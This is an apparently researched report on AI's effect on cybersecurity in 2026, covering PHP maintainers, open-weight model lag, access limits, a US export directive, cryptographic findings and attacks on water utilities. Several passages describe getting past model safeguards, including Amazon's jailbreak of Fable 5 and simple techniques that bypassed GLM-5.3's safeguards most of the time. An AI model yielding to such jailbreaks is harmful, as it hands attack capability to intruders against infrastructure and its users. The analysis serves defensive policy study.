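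AI makes old software more dangerous because examining it is now worth an attacker's effort. AI could also make that software cheaper to replace, for example if a model can rewrite an old booking system for a supported version of PHP. But someone still has to pay for the rewrite and check it, and trailing-edge organisations are short of people who can do either.

### The load on maintainers

Much of the world's software depends on very few people, many of them unpaid. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, says that between July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, didn't reproduce or weren't vulnerabilities. The team closed about seven reports for every flaw it published, and still had a backlog. AI has made reports easier to write, but the team needs as long to rule out a false one as to confirm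 a real one.

The team uses AI too. A restricted OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red helps it check whether a claimed attack works and group reports that share a cause. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. If the number of reports doubles every few months, the team probably can't keep up for long, because the human part of the work doesn't get any faster.

AI-written reports are less of a burden to maintainers when the finder checks them first. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an engineer who scanned other PHP projects with AI and sent their maintainers the results. The engineer included code that reproduced each problem, so the maintainers could spend their time judging it, and only one interaction went badly. Reports annoy maintainers when the finder pays for a scan but leaves the verification, which is most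 of the work, to the volunteers least able to take it on.

Money helps by paying for staff. The Foundation hired a developer in July to handle reports, and *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) announced a second, short-term hire to fix weaknesses that fall short of being vulnerabilities, partly because each of those fixes prevents future reports. But few people understand the inside of PHP well enough to repair its memory management, and even with a grant, nobody can learn to do so in a month. The security team is also changing its rules so that a majority can decide, which is a cheaper remedy for the delay of 2024.

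### Flaws in AI-written code

While AI helps to clear old flaws, it also writes a great deal of new code. Whether it adds flaws faster than it removes them depends on three quantities. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of new code by c and the number of flaws per line by q, and that checks before release miss a share m of the flaws. Compared with the old rate of unchecked human code, new flaws reach users at

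$$c \times q \times m$$

times the rate. With invented figures, four times as much code with half as many flaws per line doubles the number of new flaws if nobody checks it (4 × 0.5 × 1). If AI checks catch 70% of them, the number falls to 0.6 of the old rate. A professional software maker could plausibly get the second result, while someone who builds an app by describing it to a chatbot and never looks at the code is more likely to get the first.

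In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that code AI writes on demand is generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models write insecure code and the people using them don't understand security. He published this on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so his criticism may already be too harsh on the newest models, but his point about the users still holds.

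The year's record number of disclosures can't settle the matter, because the public record of a flaw doesn't normally show whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. The best-known cases, Copy Fail and PHP2Shell, are in old code that people wrote, and the PHP2Shell flaws are more than a decade old. A flaw that a model wrote this year may not be found for years, and one in a company's private tool may never appear in a public count.

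Schneier notes that keeping software private gives some protection. An attacker usually can't get a copy of software written for one organisation, and a flaw in a program that its user deletes after a day doesn't last long. But many of these programs will still be in use in the 2030s with no maintainer. On present evidence, AI is clearly removing flaws from widely used software with well-staffed teams. For other software, nobody can yet tell whether the total number of flaws is rising or falling.

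### Software that repairs itself

Schneier hopes for networks in which AI agents constantly scan all the software, write a patch when they find a flaw, test it on a copy of the system and then install it. The patch gap would shrink to the time the test takes, and one organisation's discovery could quickly protect everyone who uses the same program.

Commercial software licences usually bar customers from changing the code, so customers have to wait for the maker to release a patch. Schneier wants customers to be able to make their own repairs, which raises questions about compatibility and about who is liable when one of those repairs causes a failure. Open-source licences already allow such changes, so anyone could legally have repaired their own copy of PHP in 2024, but hardly anyone knew how.

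Local repair might be easier in one respect. PHP's developers struggled because any fix had to suit millions of users with different extensions. An agent that looks after one website has to keep only that website's extensions working, so it could accept a fix that would be wrong for everyone else. But thousands of sites would then run slightly different versions of PHP that nobody else had tested and the official developers couldn't support.

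The agents would also have to determine whether a repair is complete. PHP's specialists spent ten weeks on PHP2Shell with help from several companies, and part of their fix still turned out to be incomplete. Schneier is less confident that AI can patch flaws than that it can find them, because patching takes a wider understanding of the system. He also warns that attackers will try to manipulate the defensive agents. An agent with permission to rewrite any program on a network is a very attractive target, so an organisation that installs one needs a way to undo its changes and someone to notice when that is necessary.

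## Estimating how much time limits on model access buy

Slow repair of software flaws matters less while attackers lack the means to find them. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders would have it first, and other developers and the US government have since set their own limits on model access. The urgency of repairs therefore depends on how long attackers must wait for an equally good model.

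### How long attackers have to wait

An attacker who can't use a restricted model can wait for an open-weight model of equal skill, steal or copy the restricted one, build a better system around a weaker model, or trick the safeguards on a public version. Only the quickest route matters, so the defenders' head start is

$$H = \min(W_{\text{open}},\ W_{\text{theft}},\ W_{\text{system}},\ W_{\text{bypass}})$$

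where each W is the wait by one route. The answer differs between attackers. An intelligence service that has stolen a model's parameters has no wait at all, while a petty criminal may have to wait for a free download.

The time until an equally capable model is free to download is the easiest delay to measure. Testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model (one that runs only on its developer's computers) that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this estimate didn't show whether open-weight developers could repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

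By the autumn, a Chinese open-weight model had roughly matched Anthropic's restricted model of June at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot AI's Kimi with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Kimi took over a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but they do show that anyone can now download a model roughly as good as Mythos 5 at these tasks. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

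Epoch AI instead combines many cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on that index.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
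| Barry, November, combined benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | the best at the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

These lags are somewhat longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI finds for AI ability in general, and they may be slightly overestimated. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and that testers who run more closed models than open ones give closed models more chances to get lucky.

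Project Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April. Attackers may have had a comparable model by the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, which would have given those partners a lead of about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. But they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Barry's index suggests that GLM-5.3 was closer to the closed models of early 2026. If attackers had to wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the first partners had seven months. The 150 or so organisations that Anthropic added in June had about two months less.

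The best closed models have improved in the meantime. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could take over Zero Energy, the hardest network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model as good as September's GPT-6 Astra will arrive between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

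### Copies, thefts and better systems

Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House complained of "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns" against American companies and said the copies perform worse than the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier Z.ai model.

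The Decoder suggested distillation as one reason Kimi K3, the July predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so badly at exploits. This would make sense if the original model refuses to write exploits, because its answers would then contain none to learn from. Restrictions would then slow down copying too. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments. A company can do that without access to anyone else's model.

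Outright theft wouldn't show up in any of the measured lags, because a government that stole a model's parameters would have every reason to keep the theft secret. A ministry that worries mainly about foreign intelligence services should therefore treat five months as the most time that access limits could buy.

A weaker model can also do more with better software around it. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) made this argument two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, also concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. In June the security firm Aisle claimed that its own system already beat Mythos in several tests (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). Hugging Face hosts open models and Aisle sells its system, so both had an interest in the conclusion.

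An experiment with Firefox gives better evidence. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that stole a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. This worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing.

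But getting the system to work had cost more than $100,000, and spending a similar sum on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team warned it. So a beginner with $1,000 can't yet mount this kind of attack, but an organised gang could easily afford to, and limits on the best closed models do nothing to prevent it.

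### How developers restrict access

The strictest limit is to give access only to a list of named partners. Project Glasswing works this way, and each organisation has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model. Such a list can't grow very far, but Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

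Identity checks can extend access to more people. Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic plans to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. The developer is then responsible for telling real security testers from impostors, such as the spies who posed as testers in September 2025.

Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with safeguards. The two differ mostly in what Anthropic blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how June's version blocked requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for signs of harmful hacking. A request to find flaws in code may come from the code's owner or from an intruder, so Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

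A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks only get into the safety margin or unlock one narrow skill, but a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of attacks. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will.

Safeguards on an open-weight model are much weaker, because users can remove them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. A well-run firm needs about two weeks to install one update, so the delay gave most defenders very little time.

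### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

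The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The department had consistently held that using American software over the internet was not an export. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The US government still wanted some limits, since it also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

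The department's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. According to Tech Policy Press, part of the worry was that Chinese groups might use them to attack American infrastructure. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit.

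The Amazon report was weak evidence for the general fear, though the fear was reasonable. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get for free. Anthropic still added a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

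In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe objects to the whole approach of limiting access. Saxe, who has worked in security for many years, writes that hired testers nearly always managed to break into the companies that employed him. He argues that attackers could already get in when they wanted to, so finding more unknown flaws would help them little. Defenders, he says, have a large backlog of neglected work and have never had enough people to do it. He thinks AI could supply the labour, but only if thousands of ordinary security teams, students and volunteers can experiment with the best models. He also points out that people raised the same fears about earlier tools for finding flaws, which ended up helping defenders.

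Part of his evidence was that breaches hadn't surged. AI-driven attacks have increased since then, but they used known flaws, which supports his view that attackers aren't held back by a lack of unknown ones. His argument is weaker for projects with overloaded maintainers, such as PHP, because giving more people the means to find flaws doesn't add people who can fix them.

Other governments drew a different lesson. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Mosk's comparison showed that access had already widened the gap between firms in different countries. A country whose defenders lose access may also still face attackers who have similar models.

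Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier models. Open-weight models are a cheaper fallback, but the best are Chinese, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing the next ones.

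The directive also used up some of the time that restrictions were supposed to provide. Mythos 5 came out about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and most users outside the United States lost nearly three weeks of that time.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a cryptographic problem that can't be patched in the usual way. Copy Fail was a mistake in one program, and one change to that program fixed it. A cryptographic method is a mathematical procedure that thousands of products share, for example to encrypt a bank's connections or to prove who signed a document. If the method is weak, even a product that follows it perfectly is weak. No company can fix it alone, because both ends of a connection have to use the same method. Even after the method is replaced, anyone who recorded messages encrypted with it may still be able to read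 them.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods rest on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now.

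OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which cryptographic methods are affected and will not publish how they found the weaknesses (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). This leaves both attackers and defenders guessing. Bitcoin, for instance, uses elliptic curve mathematics to prove who authorised a payment, and its users can't tell whether the findings affect it. Official warnings on 2 December didn't help much. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, but in a joint notice the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit.

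The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The agency denies that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but three days later Anthropic announced that it would stop every customer, without exception, from doing codebreaking work with Claude.

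One argument for a pause is that every new finding must be kept secret until the world has switched methods. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argues against a pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The announcement supports her view, because two companies found such weaknesses separately within months and a third could too. The companies haven't revealed whether they found the same weaknesses. A pause at two American companies would also stop the work of the people most likely to warn everyone else.

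Keeping the findings secret is easier to defend than pausing the research, but the secrecy may not last long enough. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Nobody has measured the lag for cryptography, and it may well be longer. Still, an organisation that needs several years to replace its encryption can't count on the findings staying secret that long.

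### What the time is worth

Suppose that attackers with a new model would cost a group of organisations $10 million a month while all the flaws remain, and that the losses fall steadily to zero as the group installs its repairs. All these figures are invented. If the repairs take F months and start H months before attackers get the model, the total loss in millions of dollars is

$$10 \times \frac{(F-H)^2}{2F}$$

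as long as H is no larger than F.

| Case | Months of repair before attackers get the model | Months the repairs take | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 0 | 12 | $60 million |
| Attackers wait six months and repairs start immediately | 6 | 12 | $15 million |
| The same wait, but the limits slow the repairs | 6 | 18 | $40 million |
| Attackers wait six months and nobody repairs anything until then | 0 | 12 | $60 million, six months later |

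A delay of half the repair time removes three quarters of the loss, because attackers find fewer flaws when they arrive and defenders finish repairs sooner afterward. Earlier months of delay save more, with the first saving $9.6 million and the sixth $5.4 million.

This also gives a way to judge Saxe's objection that limits on access do harm if they keep out the people who would have done the repairs. With these figures, a six-month limit is still better than none unless it stretches the repairs from 12 months to more than 22. That could happen to small security teams that the limits shut out completely, but it is less likely for a large software maker that gets early access.

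Mozilla and the big cloud companies, which install fixes for their users, are probably close to the second row of the table. Overloaded open-source projects are closer to the third.

An organisation that does nothing during a six-month delay suffers the same losses six months later. If its software has no maintainer, even a delay of several years only postpones the attack, unless the organisation replaces or disconnects the old machine running that software in the meantime.

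## Judging the danger to water, power and other essential services

If a town loses the computer that controls its pumps, it may lose its water, which is more serious than the data and working hours an office loses when a server fails. These control computers are often old and hard to patch. Attackers reached many of them in 2026 but did surprisingly little harm, and it is difficult to judge whether that will last.

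### How industrial computers differ from office computers

The equipment that opens valves and doses chemicals runs on small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. Utilities can't update them whenever they like, according to Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, quoted in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). The manufacturer has to certify the fix, the plant may have to stop while someone installs it, and sometimes no fix exists. Much of this technology is decades old. Stopping a water plant is harder than restarting office computers, because people need water at all hours.

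Industrial equipment is also delicate. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt it, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. Testing the equipment for weaknesses carries some of the same risk, which gives operators a decent reason to leave a working system alone.

Many controllers have little protection against intruders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) describes how contractors often set them up for small utilities with default or weak passwords. The utility may not know that a controller is reachable from the internet. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, says in The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that an outside supplier usually created the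 connection.

Small operators have hardly anyone to check their systems. In Cavendish, Vermont, two people run both water and wastewater. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, has kept remote monitoring out of his own system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. This is less convenient, but it gives a hacker abroad far less to connect to.

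The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts nearly 49,500 American water systems that supply the same residents all year. About 40,000 of them serve 3,300 people or fewer each, and together these small systems supply only 7% of the customers, or about 23 million people. In 2024 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people, and found critical or high-risk flaws in 97 of them, which together serve 26.6 million people. If the flaws are still there, repairing those 97 systems would protect more people than repairing all 40,000 small ones.

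### From a login to lasting damage

A headline about a hacked water plant can mean that an attacker logged in to a controller, cut off the water supply or ruined a machine. These outcomes differ enormously in how much harm they do and how hard they are to achieve.

A break-in at a water or power system may cause no harm for years. American officials have long warned about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that has hidden inside US infrastructure, possibly so that it can disrupt services during a war over Taiwan. Customers wouldn't notice an intrusion like this, but it removes one of the obstacles to a later attack.

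To stop a service, an attacker has to make a change that matters and that staff can't quickly undo. In December 2015, hackers linked to Russia cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

Causing lasting physical damage usually takes more knowledge, because the attacker has to understand the machinery and get past any safety devices that work without a computer. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which had years to prepare and unusually good intelligence. Chris Hughes, one of Cavendish's two operators, told McLaughlin that poisoning a water supply remotely might be difficult, but he could imagine an attacker bursting a pipe.

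Manual operation is the main safeguard against a hacked controller cutting off a town's water. A worker takes the pump off automatic control and runs it by hand while the town uses the water in its tower. This has worked well so far, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem. On 22 July CISA warned that Iranian hackers had altered controllers in a way that could let a system become unsafe without alerting its operators. A laboratory test of the water can still reveal the danger because it doesn't rely on the controller, but the result may take hours.

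Manual operation also requires enough staff. If somebody had to be at the Cavendish plant around the clock, its two operators would each work 84 hours a week. They could probably manage that for a few days, but not for a season.

### The attacks of summer 2026

The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026, and hackers broke into American water and energy systems soon afterwards. In April the EPA and other agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers had caused disruption and financial losses. The hackers first attacked controllers made by Rockwell Automation and later ones made by Schneider Electric and Siemens, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

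The largest wave began on 26 July and reached more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls for the well and treatment plant. The town relied on its water tower and asked residents to use less water until workers took manual control of the pump a couple of hours later. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost communication with its water equipment until the Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running, and water levels and quality were not affected.

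Most of the other reports were similar:

| Place | What the attack did |
|---|---|
| Clayton County, Georgia | Brief disruption and a boil-water notice; service restored within hours after tests showed the water was safe |
| Michigan, nine systems | Service stayed safe, with no reported effect on health |
| New Jersey, two systems | Operators lost remote monitoring or control and switched to manual operation, with no interruption |

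The Michigan count comes from WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. South Dakota and Alabama also confirmed attacks. Some utilities had to keep operating by hand for longer. The FBI and EPA reported flooding and lost water pressure in some places.

Estimates of the attacks' extent grew through August. The FBI first reported attacks in at least seven states, and Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) cited an ABC News count of twelve. In late August, CISA said hackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, the first federal figure for the whole wave, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

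Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that Minnesota counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone lost water. A hundred targeted systems therefore doesn't necessarily mean a hundred outages. A hundred is also less than one in a thousand of the country's public water systems. But Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall another case where so many systems were targeted at once and operations were affected.

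US intelligence officials said Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, but their agencies had reached no definite conclusion. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government. A group calling itself APT Iran later claimed responsibility, but this is weak evidence because hackers have a reason to exaggerate. Minnesota officials said they didn't know whether one attacker was behind all the incidents.

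A small British power generator suffered a longer outage that same month. The Telegraph reported in August that hackers linked to Iran had shut it down for four days. The government confirmed the incident but did not formally blame anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The government told The Irish Times (2026) and other newspapers that the wider energy system was never at risk. Much of the other coverage repeats the Telegraph, and the public still doesn't know what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. Four days is a long outage for a plant's owner, but a national grid has to be able to cope with losing a small generator for any reason.

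The small amount of harm is more reassuring about manual operation than about the attackers. They chose easy targets, such as devices still using the default password, and several experts think they mainly wanted to frighten people. If so, the harm they did is little guide to the harm they could have done. The attacks also showed governments how many systems were poorly protected.

### The part AI played

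The July attacks are poor evidence that AI makes attackers more capable. Attackers can try a default password without a frontier model, and no agency has said that AI caused the outages in Minnesota.

The clearest official warning about AI came on 19 August, when the NSA, the FBI and other agencies said that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The agencies called this "an active threat" and said AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed to write such scripts. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. The warning is therefore evidence that attackers use AI to prepare, but not that AI has caused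 a failure.

AI could still matter a great deal here, because obscurity has long protected industrial equipment. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks says in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) that attackers once might have had to buy the devices or pore over technical manuals. With a model that has processed the manuals, attackers can do that work faster and repeat it more easily for the next manufacturer's equipment.

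Nearly all the experts quoted on these attacks work for companies that sell protection against them. They may still be right, and few other people know the equipment, but their forecasts deserve more caution than their descriptions of what happened.

### The Texas pilot

On 31 August the White House and the state of Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial of free security help for water utilities. Participants will receive an assessment of their systems, hands-on help with repairs and new defensive tools, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Forescout, provide services, according to Sabin's *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The White House had reportedly been planning the programme for months before the July attacks.

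The offer suits small utilities, most of which lack the staff to act on another warning. But Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems. To reach them all in six months, each of the thirteen companies would have to help about 22 a week, so the pilot can probably reach only a fraction.

The organisers haven't published any results yet, and the six-month pilot runs until the end of February 2027. The number of utilities that sign up will be a poor measure of safety. A better one would be the number of controllers that participants took off the internet, compared with the number at similar utilities that didn't take part. The comparison is needed because fear after the July attacks would have led many utilities to disconnect equipment without any programme. The companies may gain customers whether or not the pilot works.

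The programme is voluntary partly because an attempt to make cybersecurity checks mandatory failed. In 2023 the EPA told states to include these checks in routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the order the same year after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Larger systems must still assess their own risks and write emergency plans, but the EPA reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were breaking those basic rules.

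### Tests on industrial systems

Frenos has run the largest published study of how well AI plans attacks on industrial systems. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a complete plan |
|---|---|
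| The best three | roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test or find out why some frontier models did so badly. The test also used a fairly simple scaffold, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Frenos has a financial interest in the findings because it sells security testing to the operators they will alarm.

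A model that can plan an attack may still fail to carry it out. Frenos supplied information that a real attacker would have to gather, and no model had to carry out its plan on a working plant with staff who could intervene. As an invented example, suppose a complete plan leads to an outage one time in 50. A model that produces a complete plan in 30% of attempts would then cause an outage in 0.6% of attempts, and a model that produces one in 90% would cause an outage in 1.8%. The better model triples the chance of an outage per attempt, but more than 98% of its attempts still fail.

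In September the security firm Forescout published a test on real equipment. Its researchers already had an exploit for one industrial controller and used Claude to adapt it to a different model of controller, without the device's source code. The work cost $536 and took 8 hours (Paganini, 2026). Claude needed a lot of help from the researchers, who were specialists. When they tried to take the exploit further, they accidentally destroyed the controller.

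The researchers concluded that the difficulty, cost and expertise involved would make this kind of attack "less attractive than easier alternatives". That is right for most criminals, who can try default passwords for free. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* objects that a well-funded state may not care about the cost, and $536 is not much even for a small gang. The need for specialists is a more serious obstacle, but it is also the one better models are most likely to remove.

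A spy who accidentally breaks a controller can no longer spy through it and alerts the owner. An attacker who only wants to stop a pump still succeeds if the controller breaks, and the utility then has to find a replacement for a device that may be decades old. Clumsy attackers with AI could therefore do more harm to industrial equipment than to an office network, where staff can usually restore a computer from a backup.

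In its November study, Forescout looked for new flaws in ten widely used versions of the software that lets small devices communicate over a network, according to Geller (2026) in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. With AI, the firm's researchers found 99 flaws in 90 hours. They estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken nine months. If that means one person working full time, or about 1,500 hours, AI made the search roughly 16 times faster. But nobody tested the estimate by doing the same work without AI.

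These flaws are difficult for defenders because many manufacturers build the same networking software into their products, and each has to adapt and certify the fix. Forescout also has an interest here, since it sells security for such devices and takes part in the Texas pilot.

Defenders can run the same kind of tests on themselves. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water plant. A simulation lets a utility look for weaknesses without risking anyone's supply, which helps when the equipment is too delicate to test. But somebody has to build the simulation first, and Braham is unlikely to have one.

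### How large the losses could be

The losses from the July attacks were too small to be much help in judging the worst case, so the largest past cyber incidents are a better starting point. A White House assessment put the cost of NotPetya, a destructive Russian program that spread worldwide from Ukraine, at more than $10 billion. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the cost of the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the damage from an attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The American health company UnitedHealth reported its losses from a criminal attack on its payments subsidiary, Change Healthcare.

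| Incident | Estimated loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | over $10 billion | Victims worldwide |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion | The largest American companies, without Microsoft |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | about $3 billion | UnitedHealth's own costs only |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | The British economy |

Even NotPetya cost only about 2% of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues assume cybercrime costs each year. Measured by money alone, ordinary cybercrime has so far done more damage than rare disasters.

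These losses all came through office computers, shared software and payment systems, not hacked pumps or turbines. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a gang similarly locked the company's business computers, and the company itself then shut down the pipeline. A utility that protects its controllers but neglects its billing system may still have to shut down.

Measuring harm in money also leaves out deaths. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died during a ransomware attack on a company that processed its blood tests, and that the long wait for a result had contributed to the death. Deaths like this are hard to count, since a delay is usually one cause among several.

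Published worst cases are far larger. In 2015 Lloyd's, an insurance market that sells cover against such events, and the University of Cambridge imagined an attack that damaged 50 generators in the northeastern United States and left 93 million people without power. They put the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. In 2023 they estimated that a major attack on a payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, which is less than 1% of world output in that period. Both estimates come from stress tests, which assume that the attack succeeds and add up the consequences.

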